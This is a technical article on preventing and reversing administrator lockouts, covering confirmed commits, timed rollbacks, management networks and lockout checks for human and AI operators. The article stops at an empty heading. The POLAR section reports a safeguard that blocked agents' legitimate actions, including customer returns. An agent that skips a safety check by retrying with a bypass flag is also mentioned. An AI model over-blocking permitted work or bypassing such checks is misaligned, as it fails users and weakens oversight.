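Meta (2022) explains that removing every dependency between its systems would mean building the same things many times over. It therefore focuses on recoverability, meaning strong confidence that its infrastructure can recover quickly after an outage. Under this standard, a dependency may make a service slower or less convenient, but it may not stop the service from starting again. To find dependencies that would prevent a restart, BellJar runs infrastructure code under worst-case conditions, with the common services down.

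@Scale's summary of a talk on the system describes sealed test environments where nearly all of Meta's supporting services are unavailable. Engineers try to bring one system back online inside such an environment to learn exactly what it needs. GitHub's hypothetical repair script would pass an ordinary test because it could download its tool and repair the database machine. In a sealed environment it would stop at the download, showing engineers that they must either store the tool on the machine or restore the download service first. They could then run the test again to find the next thing the script needs.

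Doing this for many systems should also show engineers what order to restart them in. If the login service needs the database and the database's recovery needs the login service, neither can start first, and a sealed test of each would expose the loop. Engineers can break it by giving one system a cruder way to start without the other. The results go out of date whenever someone changes the code, so a team that relies on them would have to repeat the tests regularly.

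Meta has used BellJar's tools in a real failure. According to a talk that @Scale published in June 2026, a cluster scheduler, the program that assigns work to the machines in a data centre, would not run. Engineers first moved users' traffic to other data centres, so most people noticed only a short interruption. The scheduler normally starts programs, so the engineers needed another way to start the scheduler itself, which BellJar's tools provide. They found out which machines had been running the scheduler, installed the right version on them, and started it in a recovery container with the faulty part of the code switched off. The scheduler then took control again and restarted the jobs that had stopped.

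An @Scale talk abstract about a March 2025 incident, probably the same one, describes rebuilding a whole region's control systems "on the fly" with emergency tools. Meta contained the problem within minutes and believes it would otherwise have led to a prolonged outage of the entire site.

This is good evidence that the recovery tools work when one region fails, but weaker evidence about an event like the October 2021 outage. In the scheduler incident, engineers could still reach the machines and send traffic to healthy data centres. BellJar tests whether software can start without the services it usually depends on, but in 2021 the first difficulty was getting into the routers. A company that doesn't also test how its engineers log in could pass every such test and still have a management network that needs DNS.

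### Another way in for attackers

Attackers might also use any path added for engineers, and management controllers are a particularly attractive target. The controller works below the server's operating system, so security programs running on the server may not detect an intruder who uses it to restart the machine, replace its software or watch its screen. Reinstalling the server may not remove an intruder who has altered the controller itself.

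In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in controller software from AMI, which several server manufacturers use. An attacker who could reach the controller over the network could skip the login and take full control. Eclypsium warned that an attacker could make a server restart endlessly and leave its owner unable to stop it. A controller meant to help owners recover from lockouts could therefore be used to lock them out. In June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

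Official guidance favours isolating these controllers over removing them. In June 2023 the US National Security Agency and CISA jointly advised administrators to put management controllers on an isolated part of the network, change their default passwords and keep their software updated. The same month, CISA ordered federal agencies to secure any management interface exposed to the internet within 14 days of finding it, either by making it reachable only from an internal network, preferably one reserved for management, or by putting a separate access-control system in front of it.

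Xona Partners argued that a separate management network improves security as well as recovery. Users and their applications normally have no route to it, so operators can protect it more easily than the network that carries everyone's traffic. Engineers have to manage a large network remotely, and doing so over the network customers use exposes the equipment to far more people. But Xona Partners compared a separate network with a shared one. An operator who wants recovery to be possible will often keep both, and then has two sets of entrances to protect. The separate network also connects to nearly every important device, so an intruder there could do damage that would be much harder to do on the ordinary network.

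Isolation creates a second problem because the protection can itself become a shared point of failure. If an agency puts an access-control system in front of its management interfaces, as CISA allows, engineers can reach them only while that system is working. To reach an internal-only interface, engineers usually have to connect through the company's private network gateway and log in with its usual service. These are sensible precautions, but both may be down during the incident in which engineers need the interface. Cloudflare's staff had a similar problem when strict login checks kept them from their tools.

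The two aims are easier to reconcile if the emergency path has its own security, separate from everyday systems. A console server on a mobile link can accept only a few physical security keys and check them itself, without a central login service. Since nobody should be using the link on a normal day, the company can send an alert for every connection, as Microsoft recommends for emergency accounts. An operator could also leave the link unplugged until it is needed, which would keep out remote attackers, but someone would again have to travel to the site.

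How much separation is worthwhile depends on who an outage would harm. For the owner of one rented server, the provider's console is enough, and exposing a management controller to the internet would be a worse risk than an occasional evening without access. For a carrier that connects emergency calls, a separate path with its own access controls seems well worth the risk of giving attackers another way in. At least 2,697 calls to Australia's emergency number failed during the Optus outage, though the company first reported 229.

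Regulators and the industry have not agreed on how much to prescribe. Xona Partners called redundant access to operations centres and network equipment "mandatory". In the CRTC's consultation on new resilience rules, the Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Reply CRTC 2026 226 Measures to improve telecom resiliency and reliability* (2026) argued for flexible guidance based on outcomes. It cited the British regulator Ofcom, which accepts that networks differ and that different designs can be resilient enough. The association has a point about design, because Facebook would have met a rule requiring "an out-of-band network" on paper in 2021. The Australian recommendation instead specifies an outcome, that engineers must be able to reach and use their management tools when the core has failed. A regulator could check this by having the operator cut a test site off from the core and asking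 its engineers to log in.

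## How does a timed rollback undo a change that nobody can reach?

A timed rollback can undo a change even when engineers have no way to reach the machine, including through a separate management path. The machine saves a copy of its old configuration and starts a timer when the new one takes effect. If nobody confirms the change before the timer runs out, the machine restores the old configuration.

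If a change locks an administrator out, she can't confirm it, so the machine undoes it when the timer runs out. The undo runs on the machine itself, so it needs no network route, open port or login, and nobody has to work out what went wrong first. At worst, she is locked out for the length of the timer.

A timed rollback undoes a change unless somebody confirms it before the timer runs out, so the system treats a missing confirmation as a sign that the change failed. An engineer who forgets to confirm a good change will lose it, but that is usually a much less serious mistake than a lockout.

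### The confirmed commit

The best-documented version belongs to NETCONF, a protocol that management programs use to configure routers and switches. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, a standard also known as RFC 6241, calls it a confirmed commit. It relies on a candidate configuration, a draft that a program can edit on the device without affecting the running one. A commit replaces the running configuration with the draft. A confirmed commit goes like this:

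1. The program locks the configuration, so that nobody else can change it, and edits the draft.
2. It sends a commit marked `confirmed`. The device switches to the new configuration and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds unless the program sets another length.
3. The program tests the new configuration.
4. If the tests pass, it sends an ordinary commit, without the mark, before the deadline. This is the confirming commit, and it makes the device keep the change.
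5. If no confirming commit arrives in time, the device must restore the old configuration. The program can also cancel the change and go back at once.

The term "confirmed commit" is confusing because nobody has confirmed the commit yet. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) explains that this use of "confirmed" comes from Junos, the software on Juniper's routers, and means "to be confirmed".

A program that needs more time for its tests can send another confirmed commit, which restarts the timer and may add further changes. If nobody confirms any of them, the device should return to its state before the first, according to the same erratum. The erratum awaits a revision of the standard, so a cautious engineer would check what her routers do.

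The confirming commit may also contain new changes, which seems strange because those changes would take effect permanently with no test or timer. Nokia doesn't allow this on its routers.

### When the session drops or the device restarts

By default, the device must also restore the old configuration if the session that sent the confirmed commit ends for any reason, so a change that breaks the session may be undone within seconds. But a filter that silently discards packets doesn't close the session. The device may treat it as open for some time, in which case the rollback depends on the timer.

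This default reverses some correct changes before anyone can confirm them, because changes such as giving a router a new management address have to end the session. It also requires the confirming commit to come over the original session, so the commit shows only that the old connection still works.

An option called `persist` fixes both. The program attaches a token, preferably a random string, to the confirmed commit. The change then survives the end of the session, and the program can confirm it from any session by supplying the token. If the program logs in again to confirm the change, the confirmation also proves that new logins work.

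Implementers found a contradiction in the standard about when a persistent commit ends. Under one passage, only the timer or a cancellation can end it. Under another, a device must restore the old configuration if it restarts for any reason. An erratum on file at the time also required this when a session closed normally, even with `persist`. Watsen (2019) sided with the first passage in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a thread on the working group's mailing list. Bierman (2019) said in the same thread that he would never implement the erratum, because `persist` exists to tie the change to a client rather than a session.

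The group found restarts harder to settle. Bierman pointed out that if a client disappears along with its token, nobody can cancel the change, not even the device's most privileged user. The only options are to wait for the timer or restart the device, and a restart doesn't help if the timer survives it. But some devices have to restart to apply any change, and they could never use a confirmed commit if every restart cancelled it. One proposal was to leave the choice to each manufacturer. Hansford (2019) asked in the same thread how a client would then know which behavior a given device used.

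The group left the choice to manufacturers anyway. The correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, verified in August 2019, says that a restart must cancel an ordinary confirmed commit but that a device may continue a persistent one. It gives clients no way to find out whether a particular device does. An engineer who wants to rely on `persist` should restart a spare device of the same model during a persistent confirmed commit and check whether the commit survives.

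### Routers, Linux tools and a scheduled job

Engineers at a router's command line can use the same mechanism without NETCONF. On Junos they type `commit confirmed` and have ten minutes to commit again. RESTCONF, a related protocol, uses separate web requests with no lasting session, so a token has to link the change to its confirmation. YumaWorks' *How to use the confirmed commit procedure in RESTCONF* describes a server that always requires this token.

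Two Linux tools offer a similar timed rollback. `netplan try` applies new network settings on Ubuntu and waits for the user to press Enter. `iptables-apply` loads a list of firewall rules and prompts the user to confirm that she can open new connections to the machine. That is the right thing to check, but the default wait of ten seconds is hardly long enough to check it, so a longer wait is better.

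| Tool | Default wait | What returns if nobody confirms |
|---|---|---|
| NETCONF confirmed commit | 600 seconds | The earlier configuration |
| Junos `commit confirmed` | 10 minutes | The earlier configuration |
| YumaWorks' RESTCONF server | 300 seconds | The settings before the edit |
| `netplan try` | 120 seconds | The earlier network settings |
| `iptables-apply` | 10 seconds | The earlier firewall rules |
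| Ahosting's scheduled job | 5 minutes in its example | An open firewall |

The last row needs no special tool. Linux's `at` command runs a job once at a chosen time, and Ahosting advises scheduling one before every firewall change. Its example deletes all the rules and sets the policy to accept. That gets the administrator back in, but it also leaves the server without a firewall until she notices. Saving the old rules first avoids this:

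```
iptables-save > /root/before.rules
echo "iptables-restore < /root/before.rules" | at now + 10 minutes
```

The first line copies the current rules to a file, and the second schedules a job to restore them. She then makes her change and tries to log in from a new terminal. If the login works, she cancels the job with `atrm`, which is equivalent to a confirming commit.

A scheduled job can reverse almost anything a command can reverse, including an edited SSH configuration. But the administrator has to write the undo herself, and a mistake in it will show up only when she is locked out. Running `atq` confirms only that the job is scheduled. She could test the restore command by running it by hand before the change, when it should have no effect.

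### Ten minutes or two hours

Suppose that at 14:00 an engineer sends a router a faulty filter that drops all traffic, including her own. The nearest technician is an hour's drive away. The times below are invented, but the steps are ordinary.

| Time | With a ten-minute timer | Without a timer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The filter takes effect and her session freezes | The filter takes effect and her session freezes |
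| 14:04 | She realises what has happened and waits | She realises what has happened and phones the technician |
| 14:10 | The router restores the old configuration | The technician looks for the keys and a serial cable |
| 14:11 | She logs in and looks for the mistake | |
| 14:20 | | The technician sets off |
| 15:20 | | The technician reaches the building |
| 15:40 | | The technician gets through the doors and connects a laptop |
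| 15:50 | | She dictates the undo and traffic returns |

The outage lasts 10 minutes with the timer and 110 without it. The 110 minutes also depends on her knowing straight away which change to reverse. At Rogers in 2022, engineers took about 14 hours to identify the change. If the distribution routers there had been running a ten-minute timer, they would have restored the deleted filter at 4:53 a.m., before anyone had a theory about the cause. Some core routers had already crashed and might still have needed restarting, but the flood of routes would have stopped.

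### Two spacecraft

Commands from Earth turned the antennas of two spacecraft the wrong way, one in 1982 and the other in 2023. No technician could reach either spacecraft, so both depended on what they could do without instructions.

The Viking 1 lander had been on Mars since 1976. One of its two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the main dish. Both directions of communication therefore relied on a stored program that kept the dish pointing at Earth. On 19 November 1982, engineers sent the lander new instructions for charging its ageing batteries. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that the instructions overwrote the memory holding the dish's pointing data. (NASA's short history of the mission blames a "faulty command" and gives the date as 11 November.)

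The engineers first suspected a tripped low-voltage switch and took about a week to discover the overwritten data. They then spent three months sending commands and got no reply. Some of the early commands could not have worked because the team had left out a bit sequence that had to come first.

In January 1982, engineers had loaded a timer program onto the lander in case its receiver broke. The program would switch on the transmitter if eight scheduled contacts in a row passed without a command from Earth. Mudgway mentions nothing in it that would restore the pointing data, and the lander apparently had no old configuration to go back to, so it would have transmitted towards the wrong part of the sky.

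A saved copy might not have rescued the lander. The engineers calculated that their signal was strong enough to reach it even with the dish off target, yet nothing they sent had any visible effect. One theory was that low voltage had also switched off the computer, in which case no rollback timer would have run.

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands pointed Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, which was 19.9 billion kilometres away. According to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), this stopped the spacecraft from receiving commands or returning data. But Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake.

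In the end, the team didn't need the scheduled reset. A ground station in Australia sent what JPL called a "shout", telling the spacecraft to turn round, and data began to arrive on 4 August. If the shout had failed, the team could have fallen back on the reset. DW's *NASA detects 'heartbeat' after losing contact with Voyager 2* reported that controllers doubted the shout would work. They tried it because, as the mission's Suzanne Dodd put it, October was "a long time to wait".

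Unlike a confirmed commit, Voyager's reset happens whether or not anybody has confirmed anything, and it points the antenna at Earth again instead of restoring the previous setting. It therefore covers mistakes that nobody thought risky enough to need a timer. Some companies do much the same with servers, using software that reapplies a stored configuration about every half-hour. If the stored configuration contains the mistake, the software will keep reapplying it.

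### How long the timer should run

The timer has to be long enough for the change to take effect and for someone to test it, including by logging in again. If the change goes wrong, the outage lasts until the timer runs out. A command took 18.5 hours to reach Voyager 2 and the reply took another 18.5, so a confirmed commit on the spacecraft would have needed a timer longer than 37 hours.

Let $p$ be the chance that a change causes a lockout, $T$ the length of the timer in minutes, $q(T)$ the chance that the tests are still running when it expires, and $R$ the cost of reversing a good change, measured in minutes of outage. The average cost of a change is then:

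$$C(T) = pT + q(T)R$$

Suppose that 2% of changes cause a lockout and that an unnecessary reversal is as bad as 5 minutes of outage:

| Timer | Chance that tests overrun | Lockout cost | Cost of needless reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 minutes | 1% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The numbers are made up, but they show why very short and very long timers both work poorly. An engineer who knows roughly how long her tests take can choose a better timer than the default. Two or three minutes may be enough for a firewall rule that she can test with one login. If the device allows it, she can also start with a short timer and renew it with follow-up commits as she works, so that a lockout at any point means only one short wait.

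A missed contact is a good sign of failure only if it is unusual. The Viking engineers often missed contacts with the lander for ordinary reasons, such as another mission needing the ground antenna. In 1981 they could not schedule 17 of 48 possible sessions. That probably explains why the lander waited for eight missed contacts, or 56 to 64 days, before transmitting by itself.

Attempts at repair can also restart the timer for an automatic recovery. After giving up on restoring contact, the engineers planned to listen on 5 May 1983, which JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) gave as the first date for an automatic transmission. Mudgway's log records the team listening for one in early February. The dates may differ because any recovery command the lander received would have reset its count to zero. Similarly, an engineer who keeps sending follow-up commits to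 a router over a half-working connection may be delaying the automatic rollback.

### How a timed rollback fails

The easiest mistake is to confirm the change over an old session that connection tracking has kept alive, when the change has blocked new logins. Confirming cancels the rollback, the only thing that would have let the engineer back in. NETCONF makes this mistake more likely because, by default, it requires the confirmation to come over the original session. Before confirming, she should log in again over the route she would use in an emergency.

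A script that sends a confirmed commit and then confirms it a few seconds later without testing gets no protection from the rollback. The same is true of an AI agent that treats the confirmation as just another step in its plan. Enns recommends testing between the two commits, and suggests checking that the device still answers the program, comparing its routing table with the earlier one, and looking for evidence that the change has worked. A device can answer the program and still refuse logins, so the tests should also include a new login. If the script runs in the same building as the router, its tests may pass while everyone outside is cut off.

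Some damage appears only after the rollback timer expires. When Cloudflare deleted a storage key that was still in use in March 2025, the first failures came 61 minutes later, so engineers using a ten-minute timer would have confirmed the change before anything failed. Cached permissions and unexpired tokens cause the same kind of delay. A longer timer helps only a little, since few people will wait 12 hours to see whether a token renews. It is better to test what might break, for example by requesting a new token with the new settings.

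A rollback also restores only what the machine saved. If an administrator locks herself out with `ufw enable` and her scheduled job puts the old iptables rules back, she can log in again, but the next restart will bring back the firewall that locked her out. Scheduling `ufw disable` instead would both remove the firewall's current rules and stop it from starting at boot. Nokia lists changes that its confirmed commit can't cover, including the settings for lawful interception. It also warns against using confirmed commit to switch a router to the older "classic" way of managing its configuration, because the router would change over before it received the confirmation. No rollback can bring back a deleted secret key or restart a neighbouring router that has crashed.

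A rollback timer can be lost before it runs. If an administrator starts a countdown in her SSH session, it may end when the session does, which is when she needs it. Jobs scheduled with `at` are stored on disk and normally survive a restart, but a temporary timer held in memory does not. Losing the timer does no harm if the restart also discards the new rules. If she has already saved them, the server restarts with the faulty rules and no timer.

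Finally, the rollback can undo other people's work or lock them out. Suppose she sends a confirmed commit at 14:00, and at 14:05 a colleague adds a rule that lets the on-call engineer in from home. If nobody confirms, the router may return to its configuration as of 14:00 and delete the new rule, locking out the engineer, who had nothing to do with her change. If the timer reverses a security fix, it reopens the hole for any attacker who was using it.

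Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration beforehand so that other people's changes don't interfere. Locking also guards against one engineer committing a colleague's half-finished access list from the shared draft and making the device unreachable. Cumming and Wills (2026), in *NETCONF/RESTCONF Private Candidates*, propose giving each client its own draft, which would prevent that accident. However, a rollback could still remove changes that someone else had already committed. A lock would prevent this too, but it would also keep the colleague from adding the on-call engineer's rule until the timer ended, which is another reason to keep the timer short.

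## How can an agent detect that an action will lock it out?

A lockout check tests, before a change takes effect, whether whoever is making it could still reverse it afterwards. It is meant to prevent a lockout, whereas a timed rollback ends one that has already begun. A human or AI operator can run the check by hand, and a few services run one automatically.

### Two safeguards in Amazon's cloud

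AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds the encryption keys that protect customers' stored data. These are separate from the access keys that programs log in with. Every encryption key has a policy that lists who may use the key and who may change the policy. If a customer writes a policy that lets nobody change it, she can no longer manage the key.

A caller replaces a KMS key policy with the PutKeyPolicy operation. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, the new policy must allow the same caller to run PutKeyPolicy again. KMS checks the proposed policy to test whether the caller will have access after the change. Testing the caller's current access would be pointless, because the request could not have been made without it.

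The check covers only the caller, and only at the moment of the request. For example, a script that creates keys might send a policy naming its own role as the sole administrator. KMS accepts the policy because the script could change it again, but the human administrators immediately lose control of the key. If somebody deletes the role in a later clean-up, nobody can change the policy, and deleting the role does not trigger the check again.

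KMS can accept a policy that doesn't do what its author intended. AWS warns that a policy statement has no effect if it lacks an action or a resource. The KMS website reports this as an error, but PutKeyPolicy accepts the policy. An administrator who tries to let a colleague use a key with such a statement gets a success message, even though the colleague still has no access. Scripts and AI agents usually call PutKeyPolicy directly, so they are more likely to miss the mistake than someone using the website.

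A caller can also skip the check by setting `BypassPolicyLockoutSafetyCheck` to true. AWS advises this only when the intent is to stop the caller from changing the policy later, which might suit a set-up script that should keep no power over the keys it creates. But a program that responds to an error by retrying with the bypass loses the check's protection. Administrators can write a permission rule that denies any request using the bypass, which seems sensible for every login that an AI agent uses.

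S3 relies less on checking and more on recovery. A caller who means to give up the right to change a bucket's policy can confirm this with a flag, though AWS does not support the flag for directory buckets. The root user can repair a locked bucket no matter who caused the lockout or when it began, so this power protects more people than the KMS check does. Only an organisation-wide policy or a policy on a VPC endpoint (a private connection between a customer's network and AWS) can block the repair.

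A third approach is to scan for known mistakes before anyone makes the change. Palo Alto Networks' *S3 bucket policy allows lockout all but root user* describes a rule for Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from text files. The rule flags files containing a bucket policy that denies everything to everyone. The suggested fix is to replace the asterisk that stands for everyone with one named login. This removes the flagged pattern, but if the login belongs to the bucket's administrator, the policy still locks her out.

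### A procedure for any change

These checks each look at one permission. A firewall rule or a change to a login service can break any part of an access path, so an operator has to look at all of them:

1. Write down the exact commands that would undo the action.
2. For each access path, list everything those commands need: a network route, an open port, name lookup, a login, permission, the machine that holds the tools, and the operator's own process. For an AI agent, that process includes its connection to the language model. If an item needs something else in turn, add that too.
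3. List everything the action changes, including delayed effects, such as a token that will not renew or a saved setting that loads at the next restart.
4. Strike out every path that needs a changed item.
5. Count the paths that are left. If there are none, treat the action as self-locking.
6. If there are some, log in afresh over one of them and make a harmless change, such as adding a comment to a configuration file and then removing it.

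Let $N(p)$ be everything that path $p$ needs, and $D(a)$ everything that action $a$ changes, now or later. A path survives if the two lists have nothing in common:

$$N(p) \cap D(a) = \varnothing$$

This test can strike out paths that would still work. It strikes out SSH when a firewall's rules change, for example, because SSH depends on those rules, even though the change may leave it working. The operator can then check whether the change really breaks it. If both lists are complete, the test never passes a path that the action breaks, so the danger is that she leaves something off them.

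Suppose a company runs its own login service on a machine called auth-1. At 14:00 an alert suggests that an intruder has taken over auth-1, and an AI agent proposes a rule on the company's firewall that drops all traffic to and from it. The undo is a single command that deletes the rule. The agent can reach the firewall in three ways:

| What the undo needs | SSH | Web administration page | Serial console |
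|---|---|---|---|
| Network route | Office network | Management network | Mobile line |
| Port | 22 | 443 | Console server's own port |
| Name lookup | Company DNS | Company DNS | None (numeric address) |
| Login | Token from auth-1 | Password that auth-1 checks | Key that the console server checks |
| Permission | Firewall administrator | Firewall administrator | Local account on the firewall |
| Tools and process | Agent's server, language model | Agent's server, language model | Agent's server, language model |

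SSH and the web page use different networks and ports, but both need auth-1. The action makes auth-1 unreachable, so the agent rules out both and is left with the serial console.

If the agent got its token at 13:40 and the token lasts an hour, SSH would keep working until 14:40. If the agent added the rule and tested SSH at 14:05, it would conclude that it still had access.

The agent tests the console before it acts. It logs in over the mobile line and tries to add a comment to the firewall's configuration, but the firewall refuses because the local account can only read settings. The rule would therefore lock the agent out, leaving it no way to run the one short command that undoes the rule. If the agent had only read the configuration, the test would have passed.

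A successful console test before the action is evidence that the console will work afterward, because the action changes nothing the console needs. The same test over SSH would also succeed, but it wouldn't show whether SSH will work afterward. All three paths also run through the agent's own server, so the agent would have had to reject them all if the proposed rule had isolated that server instead of auth-1.

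### Network analysis

Software can do much of the work of predicting what a routing change does to a large network, which is difficult by hand. Batfish reads the configuration files of a network's routers and firewalls and calculates, without touching the live network, where each device would send a packet. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* that many large companies use it. They tested it on data from 11 real networks and found that it can analyse networks of thousands of devices within minutes.

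Batfish's *Introduction to Forwarding Change Validation* works through a job much like the maintenance that preceded Facebook's outage. An engineer wants to service a core router, so she edits a copy of its configuration to shift traffic onto the backup router. Batfish first confirms that no incoming traffic would still use the first router. It then compares the network before and after the change, looking for packets that would arrive in one version but not the other. It finds that the backup router would discard traffic to a web server because of a forgotten route. She removes that route from the copy, and a second comparison finds no differences.

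To check for a lockout, she would ask the same question about SSH packets from her computer to each router. She would also have to ask it about the replies, since during Datadog's 2023 outage its machines could send packets but not receive replies.

*Differential Network Analysis* (Zhang, Gember-Jacobson and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool built to find which machines could reach each other before a change but not after it. The tool recalculates only what the change affects. On real and synthetic changes it took a few seconds, up to a thousand times faster than the leading alternatives. That is fast enough for an operator to run it before every routing change.

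Comparing two versions of a network doesn't usually show what happens if a cable then fails. *LIGHTYEAR* (Tang, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that can guarantee some properties whichever devices and links fail. The tool breaks a question about the whole network into small checks on individual routers and connections. A major cloud provider used it for six months on a network of hundreds of routers, and it found bugs that engineers then fixed. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory trial, though it concerns connectivity in general, not operators' own access.

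By default, Batfish also switches off management interfaces in its model of the network, according to *Batfish Caveats when Modeling Management Networks*, an article by the training company Packet Coders. It recognises these interfaces by their names, such as those beginning with "mgmt". Anyone checking whether a change would cut off the management network must first turn this setting off. Otherwise, the comparison may find no lost connections on that network because the model leaves its connections out.

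### Permissions and hidden dependencies

Network analysis can show that a login page is reachable but not whether the login will work. Cloud providers offer simulators for that. AWS's policy simulator evaluates whether a login's policies would allow a chosen action, without carrying it out. Google Cloud's simulator replays recent access attempts under a proposed policy and lists those that would have a different result. This can reveal a program whose access nobody had thought to check. But if nobody has used an emergency account recently, the simulator would not warn that the account was about to lose access, because there would be no attempts to replay.

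Tool dependencies are harder to find because people often don't know about them. GitHub now traces them while its deployment scripts run. It puts the script in a separate group of processes and sends that group's DNS queries through its own small program, which refuses queries for a list of sites that would create a circular dependency. The block applies only to the script because the rest of the machine is still serving customers. The program also records which command made each refused query and lists every site the script contacted.

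The tool went live after a six-month rollout. GitHub doesn't say how many dependencies it has found and expects it to miss some. If a script downloads a repair tool only when the database is down, tracing the script on an ordinary day won't show that it depends on the download site. Meta's BellJar covers more of these cases by switching off the supporting services first.

### A simulated copy of the network

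With a complete copy of the network, an operator could make the change there, try to undo it and see whether that worked. *SENTINEL-RL* describes a system with a sandbox that is supposed to do roughly this before the system isolates a machine or disables an account.

The tests covered other parts of the system. Its designers used login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that include attacks staged by testers. On events the system had not been trained on, 91 percent of its detections were correct, and it caught 87 percent of the staged attack events. The median time from the first sign of trouble to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds. The designers divide that time into six stages, none of which is a simulation of the proposed measure.

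The trained part of the system also chose only among investigative steps, such as checking a firewall or giving a verdict, so these results don't measure how well the sandbox predicts a lockout. The designers discuss the sandbox, the reversal scripts and the approval rules as things companies would need, and report no results for any of them.

The design is still good for catching mistakes like isolating the only DNS server, but how much it would catch depends on what the copy contains. A copy built from observed logins and connections may leave out a console server that engineers use once a year.

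### Can a program find the undo?

In the procedure above, the operator writes the undo herself. Researchers in automated planning, the field that studies how programs work out sequences of actions, have tried to find undos automatically. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use a standard model in which a state $s$ is a set of facts that are true. An action $a$ has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and lists of facts that it adds and deletes. Taking the action produces a new state:

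$$a[s] = (s \setminus \mathit{del}(a)) \cup \mathit{add}(a)$$

A reverse plan $\pi$ is a sequence of actions that someone can carry out in the new state $a[s]$ to return to the old state $s$, so that $\pi[a[s]] = s$.

Whether a planning model treats closing port 22 as reversible depends on the preconditions of the undo action. If "open port 22" has none, the reverse plan is one step long and the model doesn't capture the lockout. "Open port 22 over SSH" requires port 22 to be open, so closing the port makes that undo impossible. "Open port 22 from the console" requires a console login, which closing the port doesn't affect, so an administrator with that login still has a reverse plan. Planning theory can therefore describe lockouts correctly if the preconditions include the access path and the model contains only the actions that the operator in question can take.

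Faber and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single plan of reasonable length can reverse an action from every state in which the action is possible. No known method for finding such a plan is fast in all cases, although checking a proposed plan is quick. This is a practical reason to write the undo plan before taking the action.

An undo may also fail and need repeating. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a program that shops online and wants to reverse an order, putting the item back in its basket. Cancelling, searching and adding an item to the basket each cost 1, and returning a delivered item costs 10. Reversing the order therefore costs at least 3 if it has not shipped and at least 12 if it has. But an item can sell out before it reaches the basket, so the program may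 have to search again any number of times, and the cost has no upper limit.

The same distinction applies to lockouts. An engineer who relies on phoning a technician might get back in after one call or call all night without an answer. It is natural to measure how bad a lockout is by the effort needed to get back in through the easiest remaining path, but she will miss this uncertainty if she considers only the best case. Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting a program act alone when it is guaranteed to be able to reverse the action with acceptably little effort, and having it ask a person otherwise. They evaluated their method on standard planning problems, not on live systems.

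### What POLAR's tests found

Kang and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea with AI agents. Their program, POLAR, checks each change that an agent tries to make in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A person decides beforehand which tools can undo which others. An exact reversal can score up to 1, one that involves a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an action that can't be reversed scores 0. POLAR looks for a sequence of reversing steps and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. If it finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the action.

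The researchers tested six language models in the three settings, attempting 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations. POLAR raised the average task reward, a measure of how well the agent did its job, in only eight of them. The four models that were weakest at the airline tasks without POLAR gained between 0.11 and 0.18 there. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR. In the shop, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times, and customers may well have had good reason to ask for those returns.

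The gains may not come from the search for an undo. In a further test at the airline, the researchers let POLAR accept only exact reversals. None existed there, so the program blocked nearly every change, yet the reward still rose by 0.087, versus 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues accept that they can't separate the benefit of the search from that of refusing almost everything. Reward also doesn't measure harm prevented, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

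POLAR has a more basic weakness as a lockout check, because the tested version compares the reversing steps with the current state and does not simulate the state after the action. If someone listed "open port 22" as the reversal of "close port 22", it would probably approve the closure. Catching the lockout would require listing what each reversal needs and checking that those needs would still be met after the action.

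### Why a check can miss a lockout

The most common gap is probably an undocumented dependency. When Cloudflare disabled its R2 gateway in February 2025, the engineers' administration tool turned out to need R2. Even a careful operator would have expected the tool to keep working if R2 was missing from its list of dependencies. An ordinary test beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because R2 was still running. The operator would have needed to test the tool with R2 switched off, or at least trace which services it contacted.

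The checker can also be wrong, as Facebook's audit tool was. Brown and colleagues found that most errors in Batfish's model came from router behaviour that manufacturers had never documented. For example, the manual doesn't cover what a router does with incoming routes if its configuration refers to a filter that does not exist. The developers now test such cases in an emulator, which has greatly reduced the errors, but they do not claim that the model always matches reality. The tutorial's claim that engineers can deploy a checked change "with complete confidence" is less cautious.

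People can also give the checker the wrong condition to test. Brown and colleagues point out that "these machines should reach those machines" could mean that every machine in the first group should reach every machine in the second, or that some should reach some. A lockout check needs to confirm that every router is reachable from at least one computer the operator can use. If it tests only whether some computer can reach some router, the network can pass with most of its routers cut off.

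An operator can guard against some of these errors by testing the checker on a change that would certainly lock her out, such as a rule blocking her own address. If the checker doesn't flag it, she knows not to trust the checker. She should also treat a crash or timeout in the checker as a warning.

Risk scores that fall with each successful change, like the one at Rogers, put too much weight on past successes. Five successes in a row are weak evidence that the next change is safe, even when all the changes are alike, because a change that fails 45 percent of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row. The evidence is even weaker when the next change differs from the earlier ones. An AI agent that treats a firewall command as safe because it worked on the last ten servers makes the same mistake if those servers had other ways in and the next one doesn't.

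People learn to ignore or bypass a check that raises too many false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 changes would cause a lockout, and a check catches nine of them but also warns about a tenth of the 990 safe changes. It then raises 108 warnings, and only one in 12 is real. Brown and colleagues had a related problem with Batfish, which correctly reported that connections could fail when packets carried forged addresses. Engineers didn't care about these failures, and a long list of them could hide a real fault.

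### What to do after a warning

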